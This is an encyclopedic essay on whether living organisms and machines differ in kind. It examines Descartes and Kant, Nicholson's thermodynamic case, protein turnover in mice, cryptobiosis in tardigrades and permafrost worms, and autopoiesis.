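# Do organisms and machines differ in kind? Living things, viruses, parasites and AI

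## What do "organism", "machine" and "difference in kind" mean?

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers and biologists have argued about whether living things are a sort of machine. Some hold that an animal or a plant is a mechanism that differs from a clock or a computer only in being more complex. Others hold that organisms and machines differ in kind, most often because an organism has to keep remaking itself by chemistry, while a machine can sit on a shelf for years and work again when someone turns it on. The answer matters in practice to biologists who try to build cells in the laboratory, and to people who disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), which has no living body, could become a threat in its own right.

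An organism is an individual living thing, such as a bacterium, an oak or a person. Every undisputed organism consists of one or more cells, which are tiny compartments of watery fluid, each inside a thin fatty membrane. Many chemical reactions run at once in each cell. Metabolism is the network of reactions by which an organism gets energy and makes and replaces its own parts. The genome is an organism's full set of inherited instructions, which cells store in the molecule DNA and copy before they divide. Some organisms live in or on another organism, their host, and take what they need from it. Viruses, which are not cells, also need a host.

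A replicator is anything whose structure affects how its copies are made. Genes are replicators, and so are prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins take the same shape. A prion has no metabolism, and a mule has one but usually cannot reproduce, so replicators and organisms overlap but are not the same group. A machine is a system of parts built to do something.

### From Descartes's clock to Kant's watch

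In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), the French philosopher René Descartes recognised only one difference between artefacts and natural bodies, which was roughly size. Craftsmen need mechanisms large enough to see and handle, while nature mostly works with structures too small for the senses. Descartes thought it was just as natural for a clock with certain wheels to tell the time as for a tree from a certain seed to bear apples, because mechanics is a branch of natural science and its explanations also apply to natural bodies. He therefore proposed to study natural bodies the way someone who knows machinery studies a machine, by looking at a few visible parts and guessing the hidden ones.

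Descartes's earlier *Discourse on Method* (1637) presents the living body as a machine made by God and "incomparably better arranged" than any human invention. The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, observes that Descartes simply assumed this difference was one of degree. Descartes did draw a sharp line around the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* entry, he thought animals differed more from rational agents than from inanimate objects.

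Immanuel Kant gave the classic reply in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), and he too used a timepiece and a tree. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not make it; a watchmaker makes them all. A watch cannot replace a missing wheel or produce other watches. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so a tree that is stripped of them often enough dies. Each part of an organism therefore exists by means of the other parts, as well as for their sake. Kant held that people cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as purposive. He meant this as a claim about human judgement, and did not think he had shown that purposes are at work in nature.

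The observation about parts does not depend on a special life force. Vitalists, who doubted that mechanism could account for life, often appealed to such forces or to immaterial causes. Vitalism faded in the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that distinguishing life from non-life became harder without it. Organisms and machines obey the same physical laws, so anyone who defends a difference in kind today has to find it in how an organism's parts relate to one another. Nicholson accepts this, and also grants that organisms and machines are both bounded systems that turn energy into work, with differentiated parts that operate together towards some end. He still defends a difference in kind, arguing that organisms need unceasing chemical upkeep and that their parts produce one another to keep the organism in existence.

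### What a difference in kind would require

A difference in kind is one that no series of small changes in degree would remove. Odd and even numbers differ in this way, because every whole number is either odd or even. Short and tall people differ only in degree, since people can be any height in between.

Organisms and machines differ in kind only if every organism has some property that no possible machine could have. A critic can therefore challenge the claim by finding an organism without the property or by describing a workable machine with it. If such a machine is possible, engineers could in principle build one by redesigning existing machines a little at a time. Dried animals with no measurable metabolism and parasites that have lost most of their genes are candidates for the first challenge, and machines that repair or copy themselves are candidates for the second.

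A difference can also pass the test only because of how someone defines a word. If "machine" is defined to exclude anything that makes its own parts, then organisms and machines differ in kind by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Stipulating that life means "carbon-based reproducing entities" rules out silicon-based life, but persuades nobody who was in doubt.

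A broad definition of "machine" can just as easily rule out a difference in kind. If everything that people build for a purpose is a machine, then a living cell that chemists assembled from scratch would be both a machine and an organism, and the difference in kind would disappear. According to the encyclopedia, most scientists and philosophers think that people could create life in principle. *The problem of defining life* (Abbott and Persson, 2026) mentions a step in that direction, the synthetic bacterium Syn-3.0, though it is a heavily modified version of an existing species, not a cell built from scratch. A defender of the difference can answer that such a cell is no longer a machine, whatever its origin. But that answer helps only if the defender names the feature that stops the cell from being a machine and shows why no robot or factory could have it.

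### Machines so far and machines in general

Much of the literature shifts between a strong claim, that no possible machine could have the property in question, and a weak claim, that no machine built so far has it. Nicholson, for example, at one point contrasts organisms with "(man-made) machines" and says that an outside agent has to decide when a machine's worn parts need replacing and then replace them. This is plainly true of cars and laptops, but showing that it must be true of everything engineers could ever build requires a separate argument.

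Descartes could have accepted the weak claim, that there is a gap between organisms and present machines. He believed that living bodies were far better arranged than any machine humans had invented, but he saw no difference in kind. We would expect such a gap whether organisms and machines had a large difference of degree or a difference in kind, so the gap does not favour either view. The weak claim could also become false as engineering changes.

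Facts about present machines are the right evidence for whether a particular existing system could keep going without human help, but they don't support conclusions about what artificial systems must always be like.

A claim of intermediate strength is that no machine made of metal and silicon could have the property, but one made of carbon compounds in water could. This is a claim about substrate, the physical material a system is made of. If it is true, the important difference is between materials, and an artificial cell would belong in the same category as a natural one.

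Whether a machine can have a metabolism depends on how metabolism is defined. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) reports a general definition from the chemist Steven Benner: metabolism is the ability to use free energy (energy available to do work) to turn matter outside a system into matter inside it. This definition does not mention carbon. An automated factory that smelted ore and made all its own spare parts might meet it, but would not meet a definition that required a network of chemical reactions like a cell's.

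### Five families of definitions

The test refers to "every organism", but there is no agreement on what counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number of competing definitions of life at perhaps thousands. Philosophers have usually wanted a set of conditions that all living things meet and nothing else does, so a single counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Processing energy can't define life because fire does it too, and requiring living things to sustain themselves would exclude parasites.

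Most of the proposals that matter for the comparison with machines belong to one of five families:

- Thermodynamic definitions start from equilibrium, the state in which no usable energy differences remain and nothing further happens by itself. A living thing stays away from that state by drawing on energy and passing disorder to its surroundings, an idea that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger made famous in 1944.
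- The chemoton is the Hungarian theorist Tibor Gánti's model of the simplest possible living system. It has a metabolism, an enclosing membrane and a template molecule that carries information, and the three depend on one another.
- Autopoietic definitions come from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Autopoiesis is the organisation of a system that continuously produces its own parts and its own boundary.
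- Darwinian definitions make evolution central. The best known is the working definition of the American space agency NASA, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".
- Cluster definitions list typical features of life without insisting on any one of them, and graded definitions let things be alive to a greater or lesser extent. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* singles out the eight criteria that Farmer and Belin chose in 1992 as the most famous cluster in the study of artificial life.

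Some of these families support a difference in kind better than others. A running refrigerator is also away from equilibrium, so the thermodynamic idea cannot exclude machines without some addition, such as a requirement that the system do the work of staying there for itself. The chemoton and autopoiesis look more promising because both include something like Kant's point about parts that make one another. NASA's definition excludes computer programs through the word "chemical" alone, which is close to the kind of stipulation that settles nothing. The encyclopedia notes that this definition might also include viruses and exclude mules. Abbott and Persson object that only populations evolve, so a definition that combines evolution with features of individuals, as textbook lists often do, fits neither an individual nor a population. Adopting a cluster definition means giving up the search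 for one property that every organism must have, and with it the first half of the test.

Abbott and Persson applied the cluster approach to real cases. They collected about 30 criteria from textbooks and the research literature, and scored 32 entities on each, from humans and yeast to snowflakes and clay crystals. They then grouped the entities statistically by overall similarity, which separated the clearly living from the clearly non-living fairly well. Among the doubtful cases, viruses fell with the non-living things, while sperm and red blood cells fell on the living side, beside bacteria that live as parasites inside other cells.

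They then checked whether the criteria could predict the label "living". When they counted all the doubtful cases as alive, the prediction was right for only 14 of the 32 entities, which is worse than tossing a coin. When they counted the doubtful cases as not alive, feeding and homeostasis (keeping one's internal state steady) were enough to predict every case correctly. The clean division therefore depends on how the doubtful cases were counted. The 32 entities also included no machines. A thermostat keeps a temperature steady, and nobody calls it an organism, so a criterion that distinguishes yeast from snowflakes may do poorly with artefacts.

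### What experts say when asked

*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025; published in *Biological Theory* in 2026) compares how 68 hand-picked scholars from biology, physics, computer science and other fields define life. The team, which included the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the biologist Michael Levin, asked each scholar to define life in about three sentences or to argue that nobody can. Three large language models then rated how far each pair of definitions agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers averaged 18 ratings per pair and used the averages to sort the definitions into eight groups.

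Two of these groups contained 66% of the definitions. The 24 definitions in the larger group described life as a self-maintaining system that pursues goals and processes information. The 21 in the other described it as a process far from equilibrium that organises and maintains itself by using up energy. Eight definitions combined self-reproduction with thermodynamics, and three treated life as information that copies itself. Four respondents doubted the value of a general definition. The remaining eight definitions fell into three small groups, one of which treated life as a category that observers impose.

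Bender and colleagues found that 54% of the definitions treated life as continuous rather than yes-or-no. This is in tension with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that people often understand the distinction between life and non-life as one of kind. Neither source can settle how the field as a whole divides, because the encyclopedia gives no count and Bender and colleagues say that their 68 scholars are not a representative sample.

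The groups also depend somewhat on the model used. Individually, the three models found between 7 and 11 groups, and all three agreed on whether to put two researchers together or apart for only 53.7% of pairs. The supplement to the journal version (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026) gives the result from only one model, in which 13 researchers form an "autopoietic" group that has no exact counterpart among the eight groups from the combined results.

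Even a firm majority for continuity would leave the question about machines open, because life could shade into non-life through viruses and complex chemistry without shading into machines. Some individual answers address machines more directly. The computer scientist David Ackley told Bender and colleagues that life is "any machine that works to preserve its patterns", which makes organisms machines by definition. The philosopher Anna Ciaunica told them that life is "not something we can create or make", which equally rules out living artefacts.

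## Do living things need constant chemical maintenance in a way machines do not?

The most detailed case for a difference in kind comes from thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. Nicholson (2018), in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, argues that an organism must keep working to exist, while a machine exists whether or not it is working. He presents this as separate from his earlier argument about purposes. He also holds that its central premise, that organisms must constantly exchange energy and matter with their surroundings, is a scientific fact and not a metaphysical claim, so biologists can check it.

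### The argument from thermodynamics

By the second law of thermodynamics, the energy available for work in an isolated system never increases, and its disorder, or entropy, never decreases. A hot cup of coffee cools to room temperature and does not reheat by itself. Organisms seem to defy the law by staying highly ordered for years, and the physicist William Thomson explicitly excluded living processes when he stated it in 1851.

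Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, explained that organisms can stay ordered without violating the second law of thermodynamics, because entropy only has to increase overall and an organism's surroundings gain more disorder than the organism avoids. He thought the sign of life was that matter goes on "doing something", such as moving or exchanging material with its environment, for much longer than lifeless matter would in similar conditions.

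The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed the idea into a general theory. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, described organisms as open systems, meaning systems that exchange matter with their environment, and said that they keep themselves in a steady state. A system in a steady state has a constant composition because building-up and breaking-down balance. It can look like a system at equilibrium, but a system at equilibrium needs no supply and can do no work. His equation for animal growth shows the difference:

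dW/dt = ηS − κW

Here W is the animal's weight, S is the surface through which it absorbs food, η is the rate of building-up per unit of surface and κ is the rate of breaking-down per unit of weight. A young animal has a lot of surface for its weight, so it grows. Its weight then increases faster than its surface until the two terms cancel and growth stops. If S increases as W^(2/3), as it does in a body that keeps its shape, the final weight is proportional to (η/κ)³, whatever the animal weighed at the start. In von Bertalanffy's example, rats stopped growing on day 50 because of a vitamin deficiency but still reached normal weight once they had a normal diet again. If the food supply stops, only the loss term remains and the weight declines exponentially.

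Von Bertalanffy concluded that an organism resembles "a machine composed of fuel spending itself continually and yet maintaining itself". He added that no such machines existed in the technology of his day, which is the weak claim about present machines. Nicholson's argument goes further:

1. Any ordered system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings runs down towards equilibrium.
2. An organism stays away from equilibrium only by taking in energy and matter all the time, so it has to be an open system.
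3. A machine at rest is already at or near equilibrium, so it needs no energy to go on existing.
4. A machine can therefore stop and start again. An organism that stops reaches equilibrium and dies, and nothing can reverse this.

Nicholson concludes that an organism is a process, more like a stream than a clock. He accepts that flames and whirlpools are also processes that last only as long as something flows through them, so his argument is not meant as a definition of life. He quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1940 that a flame is like an animal because "you cannot stop it, examine the parts, and start it again", as you can with a machine. Nicholson says organisms outlast flames because they store energy, and they also have membranes and a more complex internal organisation.

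The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that this dependence was also the origin of purpose. In *Why organisms are more than machines*, the physicist Adam Frank explains that Jonas described life in terms of "needful freedom". A cell has freedom because its boundary makes it an individual, separate from its environment in a way that a rock is not. It also always needs materials from that environment, which makes its existence precarious and gives it the purpose of staying alive. Jonas believed that even bacteria have some feeling of being alive.

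Nicholson draws a more modest conclusion. He argues that because an organism exists only through its own activity, things can be good or bad for the organism itself, whereas a machine's makers and users set the standards for it. If some organisms can stop this activity and still exist, his conclusion needs different support.

### How quickly an animal replaces its proteins

Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell, so they are a good test of whether bodies break down and rebuild their own parts. In *Turnover and replication analysis by isotope labeling (TRAIL)*, Hasper, Welle and colleagues (2023) gave mice food containing a heavy form of nitrogen for up to 32 days. New proteins contained the heavy nitrogen, so the researchers could measure how fast the old, lighter ones disappeared.

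If a constant fraction of a protein disappears each day and the animal makes no more of it, the amount left after t days is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−kt)

where N₀ is the starting amount and k is ln 2 divided by the half-life. With a half-life of two days, k is about 0.35 per day. After 20 days the stock has halved ten times, so 1/1,024 of it is left, or about 0.1%. Applying the same formula to the median half-lives that Hasper and colleagues measured gives these results:

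| Mouse tissue | Median protein half-life | Left after 20 days without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Large intestine | 1.7 days | 0.03% |
| Liver | 2.4 days | 0.3% |
| Heart | 5.7 days | 9% |
| White fat | 6.1 days | 10% |

Much of this turnover in the intestine comes from replacing whole cells, while in tissues with slower turnover the cells remain but replace their proteins. A mouse that stopped making proteins while the rest of its chemistry continued would soon die.

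Some parts of the body hardly turn over. *In utero pulse injection of isotopic amino acids quantifies protein turnover rates* reports protein half-lives in fetal mice from 1.6 hours to more than 500 days. The long-lived proteins include histones, around which cells wind their DNA. With a half-life of 500 days, 97% of a protein remains after 20 days. Hasper and colleagues also mention proteins in the lens of the eye that deteriorate over decades and cause cataracts. Nicholson's statement that an organism changes "wholly and continuously" is therefore too strong, although it fairly describes most of the liver.

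The formula applies only to an animal that has stopped making proteins but is still breaking them down. Cells do much of that breakdown themselves, using energy to clear away damaged or unwanted molecules. The formula therefore doesn't give the rate at which proteins would disappear if all cell activity stopped at once. Dried meat, for example, has no cell activity and keeps its protein for months.

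### Engines, thermostats and a car that burns its own pistons

Nicholson argues that an engine does not metabolise its fuel, even though it takes in energy-rich matter and gives off heat and waste, because the petrol never becomes part of the engine. The cylinders and pistons channel the reaction and, apart from wear, stay as they were, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it. Nicholson quotes Jonas, who says that an organism's exchange of matter is "not a peripheral activity engaged by a persistent core". We think this argument distinguishes organisms from ordinary engines. The lens of the eye may be a fairly persistent core, but the body built it from food, and no part of a car is built from its fuel.

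Nicholson also considers machines that rearrange or regulate themselves. Bicycles and typewriters change their configuration as they run, but they repeat the same cycle. A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but only within a range set by its designer. He grants that engineers can build some self-repair into a machine, but says the machine is still limited by its "fixed architecture". That is true of the machines he discusses, but he does not show that every possible machine must have a fixed architecture.

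Nicholson's last reply is to critics who stretch the word "machine" until it covers everything organisms do. His example is R. O. Kapp, who in 1954 compared the living body to a car whose chassis, pistons and bearings all contain combustible material, some of which burns whenever the driver accelerates. Nicholson asks how real cars could help anyone understand organisms if the car in the comparison has to be so unlike them. This is a good objection to the machine as a research metaphor, but such a machine could still be possible even if the comparison is useless to biologists. Kapp's car would be even more lifelike if it also rebuilt its pistons from fuel, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid this, because organisms do the equivalent under the same law. So thermodynamics alone doesn't rule out a machine that maintains itself as organisms do.

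The other half of the claim is that every organism needs constant activity. Dormancy is the obvious problem for it. Nicholson doesn't list dormancy among the objections, but he deals with it later in the chapter, where he says that organisms have no "off" switch. Metabolism slows in sleep and hibernation, he writes, and even seeds and spores keep a basal level of it. "Absolute stasis signifies death, not inactivity", he argues, because it means the organism has irreversibly reached equilibrium.

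### Animals that dry out and revive

According to *Proteomic Analysis of Tardigrades*, the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek reported in 1702 that small animals revived when he added water to dry moss. Biologists now call their inactive state cryptobiosis. *New insights into osmobiosis and chemobiosis in tardigrades* quotes the standard definition, from the biologist David Keilin, in which metabolism either becomes "hardly measurable" or comes "reversibly to a standstill". Nicholson can accept the first but says the second cannot happen. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* uses "cryptobiosis" only for a complete stop and "dormancy" for a low but measurable metabolism.

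Tardigrades are eight-legged animals, mostly under a millimetre long, that live in water films on moss and soil. When their surroundings dry out, they lose more than 95% of their water, pull in their legs and contract into a form called a tun. Some have revived after 1,604 days of dry storage at ordinary temperatures. Bdelloid rotifers are even smaller. *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters* describes them as animals of about 1,000 cells, with nerves, muscles and a gut, that can survive drying at any stage of life.

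The longest periods of dormancy in animals come from Siberian permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. *A living bdelloid rotifer from 24,000-year-old Arctic permafrost* (Shmakova, Malavin and colleagues, 2021) reports rotifers grown from a core drilled 3.5 metres below the surface. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes roundworms from a rodent's burrow about 40 metres down. Plant material from the burrow was about 46,000 years old. The worms have since produced more than 100 generations in the laboratory.

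Both dates come from material found with the animals, so they apply to the animals only if the ground had never thawed and nothing had got in from above or from the laboratory. Shmakova and colleagues point out that even particles the size of a bacterium cannot move through ice-cemented ground. In DNA from the same core, they also found a fragment of a rotifer gene that matched their living rotifers more closely than any published sequence did. This is fairly strong evidence against contamination. When they froze 144 of the rotifers' descendants at −15 °C for a week, the descendants survived no better than modern relatives, which suggests that the ancient rotifers were not unusually tolerant of freezing.

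Shatilovich and colleagues also cite a lotus seed that germinated after 1,000 to 1,500 years, and a 25-to-40-million-year-old bacterial spore from a bee in amber. We put less weight on the spore because modern bacteria are everywhere and could easily contaminate a sample. Fertility clinics store human embryos in a similar state, in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, sometimes for decades before implanting them.

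### Does metabolism stop, or only slow down?

Surviving for thousands of years does not prove that an organism's metabolism stopped. Nobody measured the worms' metabolism during their 46,000 years in the ground, and *Frozen Zoo* notes that some reactions in bacteria continue down to −50 °C. In The Moscow Times' *Arctic Micro-Animal Survives 24,000 Years in Siberian Permafrost* (2021), Stas Malavin, who helped revive the rotifers, described cryptobiosis as a state of "almost completely arrested metabolism".

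A rough calculation puts a limit on how active the worms can have been. Suppose a worm had enough reserves for ten days of active life. For those reserves to last 46,000 years, or about 17 million days, its metabolism would have had to run 1.7 million times more slowly than normal, a rate that is hard to distinguish from zero.

Researchers usually measure an animal's metabolism by how much oxygen it uses. Pigoń and Weglarska (1955), in *Rate of Metabolism in Tardigrades during Active Life and Anabiosis*, tried this with dried tardigrades. Early work relied on the Cartesian diver, a tiny floating vessel that rises or sinks as the gas inside it changes. According to *A method for studying the metabolic activity*, the diver gave inconsistent results for tardigrades, and researchers can now follow single animals with oxygen microsensors. But any instrument has a detection limit, so a reading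 of zero shows only that metabolism is below that limit. *An experimental study on tolerance to hypoxia in tardigrades* argues from theory instead that metabolism "necessarily ceases" when an animal has lost all its water. This is plausible, since the reactions of metabolism take place in water, but a tardigrade that has lost 95% of its water still has some left.

Extreme cold avoids the problem of detection limits. In *Entanglement between superconducting qubits and a tardigrade*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2021) placed a dried tardigrade on a superconducting circuit. They kept it there for 17.5 days in a near-vacuum, at less than a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. They argue that no chemical reaction can proceed at that temperature. The tardigrade became active again after they gently warmed it and put it in water. They concluded that cryptobiosis is "truly ametabolic".

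The report describes the successful revival of one animal. This is enough to refute Nicholson's claim that no organism can stop completely and live, though it would be weak evidence of how tardigrades usually fare. Lee and colleagues also cite a 1950 experiment that exposed tardigrades to about a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. Haldane's contrast between animals and machines fails here too, because the team stopped an animal, examined it and started it again.

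Nicholson is right about some other cases. *Molecular and Biophysical Perspectives on Dormancy Breaking* reports that yeast spores at 30 °C keep copying their genes into messenger molecules and making proteins, at about 5% of the rate of growing cells. Blocking protein production for about a day did the spores no harm, but stopping them from making messenger molecules killed nearly all of them. A warm yeast spore therefore needs at least some of this low-level activity to survive.

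Keilin had counted lack of oxygen as one of the causes of cryptobiosis, but according to *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade*, the biologist James Clegg found in 2001 that brine shrimp embryos without oxygen keep up a low level of metabolism.

Spores of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* seem to come closer to stopping their chemistry completely. *Role of Bacillus subtilis Spore Core Water Content and pH* reports that dormant spores keep a store of a phosphorus compound, which they can quickly turn into usable energy when they germinate. A mutant with a wetter core had none, either because it never built up the store or because it slowly used it. Normal spores are apparently dry enough inside that they don't use up theirs.

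### How a dry animal keeps its structure

Most animals die if they dry out, but some tardigrades and nematodes survive, partly by preparing for it. Shatilovich and colleagues found that far more of the permafrost worms survived severe drying if they first spent time in mildly dry air. During this period the worms broke down fat and raised their level of the sugar trehalose up to twentyfold. To trace the process, the researchers fed the worms radioactive acetate, which the worms built into fat. After the mild drying, much of the radioactivity was in trehalose.

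Trehalose protects cell membranes from damage as the water leaves. It may also help cell contents solidify as a glass instead of forming sharp-edged ice crystals. *Trehalose and Trehalose-based Polymers for Environmentally Benign, Biocompatible and Bioactive Materials* describes an experiment in which about 20% of tardigrades survived cooling to −196 °C at 400 °C per minute. Fewer survived faster cooling.

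An animal must do this work before its metabolism stops, because it can't make more trehalose or replace a broken protein while it is dry. Damage therefore accumulates until it gets wet again. *Respiration measurements of individual tardigrades* reports a high metabolic rate just after tardigrades take up water, although the rate varied a lot between animals. Some of that activity may be repair. *Integrated pathway modules using time-course metabolic profiles and EST data* says that animals in cryptobiosis can apparently "prevent or repair damage", but not how much they do of each. Bdelloid rotifers resist both drying and radiation, either of which can break DNA, so they are probably good at repairing it.

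### Stopped, but not at equilibrium

Nicholson treats stopping and reaching equilibrium as one event. They are different events, and much of his argument depends on running them together.

A dried tardigrade consists of proteins, fats and sugars, surrounded by oxygen. If that mixture reached chemical equilibrium, it would become mostly carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen and minerals, roughly what burning it would produce. The dried animal is far from equilibrium, and it lasts because the reactions that would take it there are extremely slow.

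An idle car lasts for the same reason. At equilibrium, its steel would have turned to rust and the petrol in its tank would have reacted with oxygen. A parked car is in mechanical and thermal equilibrium with its garage, but it is far from chemical equilibrium. So the third step of Nicholson's argument, taken strictly, is false of most machines.

Chemists describe how temperature affects the speed of a reaction with the Arrhenius equation:

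k = A · e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate, E is the energy barrier that molecules must cross before they react, T is the temperature above absolute zero, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the reaction. With a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, for example, cooling from 20 °C to −80 °C makes the reaction about 40,000 times slower. At a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, the exponent is about −600,000, so the reaction effectively never happens.

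Shatilovich and colleagues dried larvae of the nematode *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal, at a special hardy stage. At room temperature, most of the dried larvae were dead after about ten days. At −80 °C, dried larvae showed no significant decline in survival after 480 days, and after thawing they had as many offspring as larvae that had never been dried. Dry larvae at −80 °C have practically no means of maintaining themselves, yet they last far longer than dry larvae in the warm. Passive decay, slowed by cold, explains this much better than upkeep does, and the same cold would also preserve a car's rubber seals.

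In a footnote, Nicholson mentions other philosophers' distinction between "far-from-equilibrium" stability and "energy-well" stability, in which a barrier keeps something as it is, like a ball in a hollow. He assigns energy-well stability to machines and far-from-equilibrium stability to organisms. A dried tardigrade has energy-well stability, and becomes an active, far-from-equilibrium system again when rehydrated. The distinction is good, but it separates two states that one animal can be in rather than organisms from machines.

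In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger describes a glass of pure water beside a glass of sugar solution in a closed box. Nothing seems to be happening, but the pure water slowly evaporates and condenses in the solution until all of it has moved across. He wrote that such slow approaches to equilibrium "could never be mistaken for life" and set them aside, because what struck him about organisms was that they avoid *rapid* decay. That standard works for active organisms, but a dried tardigrade would belong with the glasses of water.

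Cryptobiosis also bears on a thought experiment by Jonas, recounted by Frank, about a God who knows only the position and velocity of every atom at each moment. Jonas argued that this God could not tell a living body from a fresh corpse, because life is a continuing activity that no momentary state contains. But if two tardigrades were at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and only one of them would revive in water, the difference between them would have to lie in how their atoms are arranged, since neither is doing anything. A God who knew that arrangement and the laws of physics could work out which one would revive.

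### What is left of the contrast

A defender can reply that a dried animal is not alive. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis* mentions the view that cryptobiosis is a third state between life and death, and Louis, in *How to put life on hold… or die temporarily*, says there is no consensus on how to classify it. If dried animals are not alive, everything alive is still active, but this is now true because of how the defender uses the word "alive". The fourth step of the argument still fails, because an organism stopped and could start again. Nicholson would also have to explain what makes the revived tardigrade the same animal as before, since he holds that an organism persists through an uninterrupted process of self-maintenance, and drying interrupted that process.

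A more cautious version of his claim still holds, because most organisms differ greatly from present machines in their ability to stop. No organism can do anything without metabolism, and most cannot survive even a brief pause in it. A laptop can shut down without changing or harming its hardware, though it loses what was in its working memory. To pause its metabolism, a tardigrade must first become dry and compact, which a mouse can't do at all.

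The need for constant chemical maintenance does not look like a difference in kind, however. Metabolism ranges from full activity in a growing cell, through about 5% of normal gene activity in a yeast spore, to nothing detectable in a dried tardigrade and nothing at all in a sufficiently cold one. A difference in kind is supposed to rule out such a series of small steps. Tardigrades are undisputed organisms, so the argument does not depend on virions, the inert particles in which viruses travel between cells.

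Jonas's idea of need still holds in a conditional form. A dried worm needs nothing at the moment, but it will need food and oxygen to move or breed again. Heating it to 500 °C would presumably still be bad for it, but not because the worm is currently keeping itself alive, since it is doing nothing to stay in existence. The reason might be what the worm can do later, or the history that gave it that ability. Either explanation would allow organisms to have interests that idle cars lack, but neither follows from thermodynamics.

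In Greek legend, the Athenians repaired the ship of Theseus for so long that none of its original planks remained. Nicholson asks whether such a machine persists in the way an organism does, since both keep their form while their matter changes. He says it doesn't, partly because an organism has to replace its parts all the time, while a ship needs repairs only when it is damaged. Dormancy undermines this reason. He also says that people repair the ship from outside, while an organism replaces its parts itself, and dormancy doesn't affect this difference. The permafrost worms needed researchers to thaw them, but then built new tissue and produced offspring on their own, whereas a car that had rusted in the same ground would have needed a mechanic.

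## Is self-production what sets an organism apart?

The central argument of Nicholson's 2013 paper is that organisms have purposes of their own because they make and maintain themselves, whereas machines have only the purposes people give them.

### Whose purposes do organisms and machines serve?

Nicholson says that a machine's purpose is extrinsic because it works towards ends set by its maker or user, for their benefit, whereas an organism's purpose is intrinsic because it works towards its own continued existence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. The pump in McLaughlin's air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which helps the air conditioner run, and that is good for McLaughlin. Nicholson concludes that an organism's parts have functions but the whole organism does not, whereas an air conditioner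 has a function as a whole.

Farm animals seem to be an exception because a cow's milk benefits the farmer, but Nicholson replies that the farmer is exploiting an animal that already has ends of its own. Reproduction is harder to reconcile with the theory. A Pacific salmon spends its last energy on spawning, which does not help it survive, and then dies. Nicholson treats parent and offspring as two instances of one self-producing organisation, which reproduction keeps going. This makes the theory consistent, but the purpose now belongs to a line of descent as well as to the individual fish.

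Some machines also seem to pursue goals. In 1943, three founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, argued that devices such as target-seeking torpedoes are purposive in the same way as animals. Nicholson answers that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. In the eighteenth century, the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later appeared to excrete it. An inspection after Vaucanson's death showed that the droppings were fake excrement that someone had loaded into the tail before each show.

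Purpose must therefore depend on how a system works inside. Nicholson says a torpedo still exists when it is off and an organism would not, but dried tardigrades are a counterexample. His better reason is that an organism's parts produce and maintain one another, and even their size and shape depend on the whole. In the 1940s, the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser raised newt embryos with different numbers of chromosome sets, which changes the size of their cells. A cross-section of a kidney duct contained five to eight cells in embryos with one set, three to five in those with two, and one to three very large cells in those with five, but the duct was about the same size in all of them. No ordinary machine adjusts its parts like this, though the experiment cannot show that engineers could never build one that does.

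Nicholson concedes that if biologists built a living cell from scratch, it would act on its own behalf despite its artificial origin. If so, intrinsic purpose depends on how a system is organised rather than on who made it, and his reasoning doesn't restrict that organisation to carbon chemistry. An automated factory that made and replaced all its own parts would seem to have intrinsic purpose too. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, adopt Nicholson's distinction but deny that intrinsic purpose alone is a "binary test separating every organism from every possible machine".

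### How a single cell makes itself

In Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, a living thing is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and its boundary, which in a cell is the membrane.

A bacterium shows how this works. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, follows the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr in dividing a cell's work into three:

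- Metabolism turns nutrients into the cell's large molecules, including proteins and the fats that make up membranes.
- A new protein is a limp chain that does nothing useful until it folds into the right shape. It folds correctly only in fluid of the right composition, which is also where fats and proteins assemble into larger structures.
- Proteins in the membrane keep the fluid right by letting nutrients in and waste out.

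Each activity depends on the other two. Transport needs a membrane and folded proteins, folding needs the fluid that transport maintains, and metabolism needs folded proteins to speed up its reactions. The cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it repairs itself.

Self-production goes beyond staying away from equilibrium, which flames and refrigerators also do. Jaeger explains that a candle flame organises itself, but an organism also uses energy to build structures that channel later reactions, such as enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions. Those structures help to build more structures of the same sort, whereas a flame doesn't make its own wick.

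Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes a bacterium from a candle or a car. It does not distinguish organisms from machines in general, and Maturana and Varela did not intend it to. They define an autopoietic system as a machine, in a passage quoted in *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (Briscoe and Dini, 2010). They contrast machines that produce themselves with machines that produce something else.

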